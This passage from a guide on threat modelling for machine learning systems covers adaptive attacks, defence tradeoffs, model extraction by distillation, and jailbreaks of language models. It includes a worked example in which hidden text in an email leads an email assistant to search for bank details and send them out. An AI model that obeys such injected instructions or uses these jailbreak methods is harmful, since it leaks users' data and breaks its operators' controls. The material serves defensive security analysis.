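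The distance between two inputs is also a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Changing "good" to "bad" alters one word of a review and makes it useless to the buyer, while a complete rewrite can keep all the praise. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but if the image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, the shift changes every pixel by the maximum amount.

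One experiment shows how much a test's result can depend on the limit. A well-known defence for classifying handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. People could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and typically produced an error within six queries.

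Distance limits are still useful. Carlini and colleagues accept that these limits don't match real threats, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that the problem remains largely unsolved. If swapping two words lifts a review from fiftieth place to first, a buyer could exploit that weakness, but if no such swap works, the shop's owner still knows little about whether a buyer could succeed by rewriting the whole text.

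### Inputs that still have to work

When an input has to serve a purpose, testers can check whether it still does so instead of measuring its distance from the original. For malware, they can run the altered program on an isolated machine and see whether it still does its job. Malware authors already disguise their code by encrypting it and varying the routine that decrypts it, so a limit on the number of altered features wouldn't describe what they do. Gilmer and colleagues found two defence papers that assumed such a limit. The text that researchers added to the end of a file to get past Cylance's detector was a large change by most measures, but the program still ran.

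No machine can fully check whether a review is convincing, so the testers need human readers. They could mix fake reviews with genuine ones and ask people to pick out the fakes. Readers' time is expensive, so it makes sense to include only the fakes that reached the top three. If 12 of 40 fakes rank that high and readers spot nine of those, the buyer has three usable reviews, and reporting 12 successes would overstate the danger.

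### Adaptive attacks

Suppose the shop adds a filter that removes oddly worded reviews. The testers repeat last year's attack, and the filter removes every fake review. This shows that the filter stops that attack, but a buyer who hears about the filter will word fake reviews more plainly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the owner changes the defence after the test, the testers have to adapt the attack again.

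A failed attack proves little unless the testers know why it failed. The defence may work, but the attack may also have been unsuitable or badly set up. For example, a defence might round a model's score to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded score the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. As with the ICLR 2018 defences mentioned earlier, inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker could look for them with a surrogate or with a method that doesn't need gradients.

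Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a broken test, including these:

- An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with less.
- Success should rise as the limit on changes loosens, and eventually reach 100%.
- Random changes should do worse than a deliberate attack.
- The attack should succeed against a similar model without the defence.

A surprising result on any of these suggests a fault in the test. Passing them all doesn't show that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and warn readers not to follow it mindlessly.

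In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) describe a defence that worked well in an experiment that didn't test an adaptive attacker. They planted a backdoor in a language model that classifies short texts as positive or negative, using the meaningless string "cf" as the trigger. They then applied a filter that deletes words a second language model scores as out of place. The filter removed the trigger every time, and the backdoor's success rate fell from about 98% to 8%. This is strong evidence that the filter works against an attacker who uses an odd string. But an attacker who knew about the filter would have a reason to choose a trigger that reads naturally, and the experiment didn't include one.

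### What later evaluations found

The 2019 advice has held up well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences it tested, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

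Standard automated tests can also use the wrong success criterion. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add a decoy class to a classifier. The usual tools try to make any wrong class score higher than the right one. The decoy's score is the easiest to raise, so the attack stops there and records a success, even though predicting the decoy does the defender no harm. Because the attack never searches for harmful errors, the test makes the defence look much stronger than it is.

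Tests of backdoor defences tend to use outdated attacks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate these defences, found that the newest of the five most frequently used attacks dates from 2021. An owner who reads that a defence "stops standard backdoors" should therefore check which attacks it was tested against.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, which no adaptive attack can overturn. But the proof typically covers only changes to the input up to a certain size, and according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this limit is usually too small to cover all the changes that people can't see. The paper concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness and the ability to scale.

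Adaptive tests used to require scarce experts, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could not be automated. AI agents can now do some of this work. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 published defences in *AutoAdvExBench*, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones on language models. As a result, both system owners and attackers will need less expert labour to develop adaptive attacks.

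### What toolkits supply

Testers usually use existing code for at least some attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library, supplies code for evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, along with defences and measures of success. It works with most common machine learning software. Its documentation lists images, tables, audio and video as data types but doesn't mention text, so the shop's testers would need to adapt it or find another tool.

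A toolkit can't supply the six details, because they depend on the owner and the threat actor. It uses default values instead, and testers who kept them would be testing a different attacker from the one described. For one standard evasion attack, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox allows 100 steps and a change of up to 0.3 per feature by default, and counts any wrong answer as a success. A change of 0.3 is meaningful for a pixel but not for a word. Another attack needs only the model's decisions, but the false buyer couldn't run it with the default settings, because its first estimate of a gradient uses 100 evaluations and the buyer has only 40 posts in total.

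An attack's code may also be weak. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison of 102 attack implementations on nine neural networks. For each network, they combined the best results from all the attacks at every size of change to the input, then measured how close each attack came to that combined result. A score of 100% means the attack matched it at every size. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute gaps like this to small details, such as how often the attack restarts. *AttackBench* (2024), which introduced the comparison, also reports coding errors in several libraries.

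A weak implementation of an attack makes a model look safe, so the owner has little reason to question the result. Testers can guard against this by first running the attack on a model they know it should break.

### When a defence changes another risk

Once a test finds a weakness, the owner will probably add a defence, and that defence may change the other risks. The simplest side effect is more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit these mistakes by submitting unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong.

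Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Let A₀ and A₁ be the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after the defence, and R₀ and R₁ its accuracy on attacks. The defence reduces the total number of errors if attacks make up more than this share of inputs:

(A₀ − A₁) / ((A₀ − A₁) + (R₁ − R₀))

If a defense lowers accuracy from 99% to 97% on ordinary inputs and raises it from 10% to 60% on attacks, it breaks even when attacks make up 2/52, or about 4%, of all inputs. The break-even share was 7.1% in one published comparison of image classifiers that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, so an owner who fears attacks more than ordinary mistakes could justify the defense at a lower share.

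Waheed and colleagues built their library to measure less obvious side effects. In one experiment, they applied adversarial training, a defence against evasion, and copied the hardened models. The table gives the copies' fidelity, meaning the share of inputs on which they agreed with the original. The figures without a defence come from a separate experiment in the same paper, so small differences may mean nothing.

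| Data | Fidelity, no defence | Fidelity, mildest training | Fidelity, strongest training | Model's own accuracy, strongest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% | 84.1% |
| Clothing images | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| Faces | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% | 66.0% |
| Small photographs | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% | 62.7% |

Waheed and colleagues compare mild with strong adversarial training and conclude that adversarial training may make models easier to copy. But only the clothing and face models were clearly easier to copy than their undefended versions, and mild training may have made copying harder. The face model also lost so much accuracy that it may have become easier to copy just because it was cruder.

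Even an occasional effect of this kind matters for the shop. The false buyer needs a copy that repeats the real model's mistakes, so adversarial training, a defence against evasion, could give the buyer a better copy for preparing evasion attacks. FRAME's calculation left the model extraction score unchanged after adversarial training, which assumes no such effect.

A defence can also help, up to a point, against a risk it was not designed for. Waheed and colleagues trained their text classifier with differential privacy on 67,349 records and measured how often a backdoor worked.

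| Poisoned records | No defence | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 2% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 99% |

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, but it is much less effective at limiting the combined influence of thousands that all shift the model in the same direction. Testers would have called the defence excellent if they had used 67 poisoned records and useless if they had used 3,367. If the shop retrained on buyers' reviews, its owner would have to estimate how many fake reviews the threat actor could get into the training data before interpreting either result. This privacy setting also reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 96% to between 88% and 90%.

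Privacy defences may also make a model more vulnerable to evasion. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct training images from a model. Simple adaptive changes to these attacks recovered much more from models protected by most of the defences tested. Under the adapted attacks, a model's robustness to evasion predicted fairly well how much it leaked, and models that leaked less tended to be less robust. The paper leaves open whether any defence can avoid this tradeoff.

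These results mean the owner has to map the profile again after adding a defence, starting with exposure. Suppose the shop's new filter tells buyers immediately when it rejects a review and lets them try again. A buyer can now test as many wordings as they like against the filter for the price of one product, so the budget of 40 posts no longer applies. The owner could keep the filter but remove the instant message, then repeat the tests.

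Combinations of defences are harder to check. None of the 11 earlier libraries that Waheed and colleagues surveyed could measure how a defence against one kind of risk affects another. Their own library can, but it doesn't yet support combining two defences that both change training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. An owner who wants to use both would have to build that test from scratch.

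## Language models and agents

The review shop's model scores reviews. Generative models produce new content, such as text or images. Many products now use language models in agents. An agent is software that prompts a model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, such as a web search, and adds the result to the next prompt.

Much of the mapping from risk profile to attacks still works for language models and agents. Attackers have goals, capabilities and knowledge, and an owner can compare what an attack requires with what a threat actor has. Poisoning and model extraction still apply. But the catalogue needs a fourth goal and several new attack classes. One of these is indirect prompt injection, which can be carried out by people who seem to have no access to the system.

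### NIST's generative taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as attacker goals and add misuse, in which someone deliberately gets round the owner's technical restrictions on a model. A user might trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime. The chatbot stays online and leaks nothing, and the people harmed may have no connection with its owner, so an owner who rates only their own losses would rank misuse too low. Their taxonomy doesn't specify which outputs to prevent, because attackers use similar techniques whatever they want the model to produce.

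It also describes the attacker's capabilities differently:

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Attacks it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some of the data the model learns from | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | The parameters, through published weights or a fine-tuning service | Model poisoning, removal of safety training |
| Query access | Prompts to the model | Direct prompt injection, prompt extraction, model extraction |
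| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model reads during use | Indirect prompt injection |

Resource control is the important addition, because a single prompt to a language model may combine the developer's instructions, a user's question and a stranger's web page, whereas everything in a review comes from the buyer who posts it.

### The supply chain

One company often trains a general-purpose model and many others build products on it, so a poisoned model can affect all of them. The training data come from too many sources for anyone to check them all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text.

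Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy a domain on the list after its owner gives it up, then replace the pages. To guard against this, the publisher can also release a cryptographic hash of each page, a short code that changes if the content does. A matching hash confirms that the page hasn't changed since the publisher saw it, but the page may already have been harmful.

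Attackers can also poison the human feedback that developers use to make a model safer, so that a secret word switches off its restrictions. Researchers have found that some backdoors in a supplier's model persist after a customer fine-tunes it, and that some survive further safety training.

### Direct prompting

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is a user who types the attack into the system. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets around restrictions on the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that people exploit by hand. One is a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker might exploit this by asking the model to play a character who never refuses, or to begin its answer by agreeing. The other is a gap in the safety training, which may not cover requests in code or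 in a less common language that the model understands.

Attackers can also search automatically for a string of text that makes the model begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", using gradients if they have the weights. Some of these strings also work on other models, so an attacker can develop them on a model with public weights and use them against a private one, as the false buyer does with a surrogate.

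Other direct attacks aim to extract information. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's text. A few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat the conversation, extracted more than 60% of these prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Attackers who already know part of a text can often extract more of it. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence to continue.

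An ordinary profile handles these attacks fairly well. The attacker has an account and a query budget, and sees the answers.

### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the system will read while working for someone else. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. SQL injection, the database attack in the earlier network example, exploits a similar flaw.

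Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations against three of the four goals:

- Availability: a short hidden instruction sends the model on a long task before it answers, or tells it that it may not use its search tool.
- Integrity: the model gives a false summary, or recommends a fraudulent product.
- Privacy: the model forwards private emails to the attacker, or persuades the user to reveal their name and then passes it on.

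The victim is often the system's own user. The attacker needs no account or access to the training data, and may never query the model. For example, researchers have manipulated a system that looks up documents by adding a single document to its database.

To defend against injection attacks, developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over other text, mark untrusted passages as data, or filter out suspicious instructions. None of these stops every attack, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that an injection can succeed. For example, one model could read untrusted text while another, with more permissions, carries out actions.

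### Four more questions for the profile

An owner who asked only whether an attacker can query the model, see its answers or alter its training data would find no attack available to a stranger who can only send an email. The profile also has to establish what the system reads, what it can do, whose authority it acts under and what it remembers. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a continually updated guide with more than 170 authors, includes similar questions about agents.

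The owner should find out who can write each thing the system reads, including material that arrives indirectly. For example, a company chatbot may search a collection of documents built from shared drives, support tickets and web pages. A customer who can't open that collection can still add text to it by filing a ticket.

The harm from a hidden instruction depends largely on what the system can do. The same instruction might produce a silly summary in a system that only writes text, and an unauthorised payment in one that can make payments. Actions that send data out need special attention. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs a system that reads text the attacker can influence, has access to sensitive data and has a way to send data to the attacker. OWASP AI Exchange calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from Simon Willison.

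An agent's authority matters because the agent can become a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a chatbot may search a collection of documents that doesn't enforce the original files' permissions, and the chatbot can then show a junior employee the directors' salaries. Developers sometimes try to prevent this by instructing the model not to reveal certain files. Prompt injection can override such instructions, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends enforcing access control outside the model.

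Some agents keep notes between sessions. An injected instruction that gets into those notes can affect later work, even after someone deletes the email it came from. Copies of a deleted document's text may also remain in the search index.

The selection rule can accommodate these answers. Let P be everything the outsider can do and knows, and T everything the agent can read and do when it meets the outsider's text. If the injection succeeds, the outsider can act with:

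P′ = P ∪ T

The owner then applies the rule again with P′. This is a worst case, since the model may follow some injected instructions and ignore others. Giving the agent another tool enlarges T, which can add attacks to the list but can't remove any.

### An email assistant with access to files

Consider an invented accountancy firm with 60 employees. Each has an assistant built on a supplier's language model, which the firm hasn't fine-tuned. The owner fears that clients' files will leak and that false messages will go out in the firm's name, but doesn't mind delays. The threat actor is an outsider who knows the employees' email addresses. The answers to the four questions are:

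- It reads incoming emails, attachments and the employee's files.
- It can search those files and send emails without asking.
- It acts with the employee's own permissions.
- It keeps notes about past tasks and reads them in later sessions.

Applying the selection rule gives this list:

| Attack class | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Included | Anyone can email the staff, and the assistant reads what arrives |
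| Memory poisoning | Included | An injected instruction could put a false note in the assistant's memory |
| Prompt extraction | Included | The assistant could send out its system prompt, which would help the outsider write better injections |
| Model extraction | Superseded | The outsider can practise on the same model by buying access from the supplier |
| Direct prompting | Excluded | The outsider can't type into the assistant |
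| Membership inference | Excluded | The firm's files aren't in the training data |
| Attacks that increase computation | Excluded | The outsider could attempt them, but the owner doesn't fear delays |
| Poisoning of the model or its training data | Referred to the supplier | The firm can't inspect either |

The main attack could go like this:

1. The outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking invoice query. Text in the background colour tells the assistant to find files containing bank details and email them to a given address.
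2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.
3. The assistant puts the email, including the hidden text, into the model's prompt.
4. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and calls the search tool.
5. The assistant sends the results from the employee's account.

Requiring the employee to approve every outgoing email would block the last step, if employees read what they approve, but data might still leak in other ways. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a manipulated model can write a link to an image on the attacker's server and put stolen data in the web address. If the mail program loads images automatically, displaying the answer sends the data to the attacker. The owner therefore has to check how the program displays text as well as which tools the assistant can call.

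Even an unreliable injection can be dangerous. If it worked in 5% of cases and all 60 assistants read it, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the attempts are independent. Assistants built on the same model may well respond alike, so they might all fail or all leak.

### Comparison with the review model

The two systems need different profiles even though both read text from strangers.

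| | Review model | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker gets in | Posts reviews as a buyer | Sends an email |
| Feedback | Sees where reviews rank | May see nothing until stolen data arrive |
| Practice | Trains a surrogate | Buys access to the same model |
| Worst direct result | A wrong score | Anything the employee's permissions and the tools allow |
| Main way to limit harm | Make the score harder to manipulate | Restrict what the assistant can read and do |

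The type of model also affects which attacks to consider. Suppose the shop replaced its scoring model with a general-purpose language model and a prompt that asked for a quality score. A false buyer could now write a review that contained an instruction to give it full marks. This would be indirect injection by Vassilev and colleagues' definition, since the shop is the model's user and the buyer is a third party. The review would still need to look genuine, because shoppers would also see the instruction unless the site hid it. The new model, like the old one, could only give scores, so the worst direct result would still be a wrong score.

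### MITRE's agent techniques

Guidance for practitioners has changed quickly to cover agents. In October 2025, MITRE added agent techniques to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and worked with MITRE on the update, counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the catalogue had 84 techniques and 42 case studies in November 2025, and an update in February 2026 added more agent techniques. The August 2026 release had 101 techniques and 68 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*.

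Many of the agent techniques correspond to one of the four questions:

| Question | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|
| What does it read? | Prompt injection, poisoning of a conversation thread |
| What can it do? | Tool invocation, sending data out through a tool |
| Whose authority does it have? | Taking credentials from the agent's configuration or from documents it retrieves |
| What does it remember? | Poisoning of the agent's memory |

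Two PromptRiskDB techniques target an agent's tools. In *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, attackers alter a harmless tool that the agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or redirecting its output. In *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, the agent calls a tool that was already malicious when the victim installed or connected to it. MITRE grades both as "realized", meaning that attackers have used them in real incidents. Attackers can alter built-in tools as well as connected ones, so the accountancy firm should check who can change the assistant's search and email tools. Connecting the assistant to an outside calendar service would add another tool that could be malicious.

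ATLAS names attacks and gives some evidence that they happen, but it doesn't narrow the list to fit a system's risk profile or rank the attacks that remain. The owner has to work out which techniques their agent's connections make possible.

### The OWASP method

OWASP AI Exchange goes further towards a selection method. With its decision tree, a system's owner first answers questions about the system's design to find threats that apply in theory. The questions include whether the model is generative, who trains it, who runs it and whether the system adds retrieved data to its input. The owner then drops threats whose impact doesn't matter in that use. An AI interviewer can also take the owner through the process.

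Indirect injection shows how the second step works. Any agent built on a language model is exposed to it in theory, but an owner concerned only about leaks of company data doesn't have to treat the risk if the system has no way to send data to an attacker. The accountancy firm couldn't use this argument even if it blocked every way to send data outside the firm, because it also fears false messages, which the assistant could still send to colleagues inside.

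The tree handles attacks that lead to other attacks better than a simple severity rating does. It includes model theft if the owner's model is either valuable intellectual property or susceptible to evasion. The shop's owner would therefore keep model extraction on the list of attacks to consider, even if the theft itself were not a concern.

However, the questions mostly concern the system rather than a particular threat actor. An owner who trains their own model has to consider data poisoning, even if the false buyer can't reach the data. The owner considers access and motive later, when estimating the level of risk. OWASP AI Exchange contrasts a spammer, who gains from evading a filter, with a patient who photographs a skin condition for diagnosis and normally gains nothing from a wrong answer. A patient faking the condition to claim compensation from a restaurant might be an exception.

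The owner also has to judge whether a supplier has done enough against direct prompt injection. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reviewing tests by the supplier or others, or commissioning new ones. It treats the acceptable result as a matter of risk appetite, so two firms could reasonably make different decisions from the same test report.

### A European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) turns some of this guidance into a formal standard. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal.

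Developers and operators must analyse threats and manage the resulting risks, and repeat this whenever they introduce or change a setting. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators may give it only the permissions it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. They must also manage the risk of features they don't use, such as image input in a product that handles only text. These requirements would lead the firm to ask why the email assistant needs to send messages without approval.

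The standard is less useful for choosing attacks. It recommends that threat modelling address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion (inferring training data from outputs) and membership inference. All three involve training data, which the accountancy firm doesn't have. Indirect prompt injection, the main threat to the firm's assistant, appears only in the introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. A firm that treated the examples as a complete list would miss it.

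ETSI's recommendation about testing has a similar gap. It says developers should check that outputs don't give operators or end users unintended influence over the system, but this doesn't cover an outsider who sends a malicious email. ETSI also lets operators choose controls based on cost and their own risk tolerance. Compliance therefore shows that a firm followed a process, but two compliant firms could still test for different attacks.

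### Distillation and the query budget

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model without permission is a form of model extraction. Someone who distils a model usually wants its abilities, such as writing code, rather than a copy that repeats its mistakes.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.AI extracted billions of tokens by mid-2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"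 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had already issued a similar warning in April, after similar claims by OpenAI and Anthropic.

A profile based on ordinary customers would greatly underestimate such an actor. The false buyer could make 40 posts, while the three laboratories that Anthropic accused earlier in the year averaged more than five million exchanges each, over 130,000 times as many. The agencies also describe requests sent through cloud platforms and resellers that remove identifying details, and through a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get round geographic restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) adds that companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

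The provider therefore has to add up the actor's query budget across all routes, and a provider that sees only its own accounts can miss much of the total. ETSI requires developers who offer outside access to a model to control attacks made through that access, and gives query rate limits as an example. Such a limit would stop the false buyer long before it stopped a company with thousands of accounts. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies want providers to look for unusual accounts and very high query volumes, and to share their findings with cloud platforms and resellers.

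Some of the alleged campaigns also used direct prompting. Providers often hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material. The agencies describe prompts that ask the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. An owner who lists model extraction should therefore consider direct prompting as a step towards it, even if they are not worried about misuse.

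Their most contentious recommendation is to alter answers subtly for suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers. If each flagged account asked the same number of questions, about 92% of the altered answers would go to ordinary customers.

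China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers' own reports show extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to protect private businesses. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

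The two governments disagree partly about facts and partly about whether the practice is an attack. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address the fraudulent accounts or disguised routes. The agencies say only that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that the state directed them. A provider can revise its risk profile without settling either question. It has to consider a well-funded company with many accounts as a threat actor, whatever the company's country.

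### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Some red-teaming tools automate the step from risks to attacks. The user picks risk categories, such as leaks of private data or instructions for violence, and the tool turns each category into specific requests. It then chooses strategies for getting the model to comply, such as role-play, encoding the request or starting with a harmless conversation.

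Vassilev and colleagues describe a common attack design that uses three models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge model classifies the answer as harmful or not. The attacker model uses this verdict to improve its next prompt, or developers train the attacker model on many verdicts. The attack requires only query access to the target and no human effort between attempts. Garak and PyRIT are open-source tools that help developers test for vulnerability to such attacks.

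Such tools save labour, but a risk category gives much less information than a risk profile. For example, "leaks of private data" doesn't specify whether the attacker is an employee typing prompts or a stranger sending an email. A tool that only types prompts into the accountancy firm's assistant tests direct prompting, which the outsider can't do. Benchmarks also differ in which attacks they cover. JailbreakBench and HarmBench measure susceptibility to jailbreaks, while AgentDojo measures whether data from an outside tool can hijack an agent, which is closer to what the firm fears.

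Evaluations have found that leading models remain vulnerable to many direct prompting attacks. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current tests may still underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could do. These results measure the models' weaknesses and don't show whether a tool chooses better strategies than a person working from a good risk profile. Researchers could test this by giving both the same system and budget and comparing which serious weaknesses each one finds.

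The judge can distort the results too. If s is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate is:

m = s × t + (1 − s) × f

If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes would give a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. Testers should therefore check a sample of its verdicts by hand, including attacks it classed as failures.

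For the email assistant, they can avoid relying on a judge by planting a fake client file that contains a unique string, sending the malicious emails from outside and watching all outgoing traffic for the string. They would also need to search for encoded versions, since an injected instruction could tell the assistant to disguise the data before sending it.
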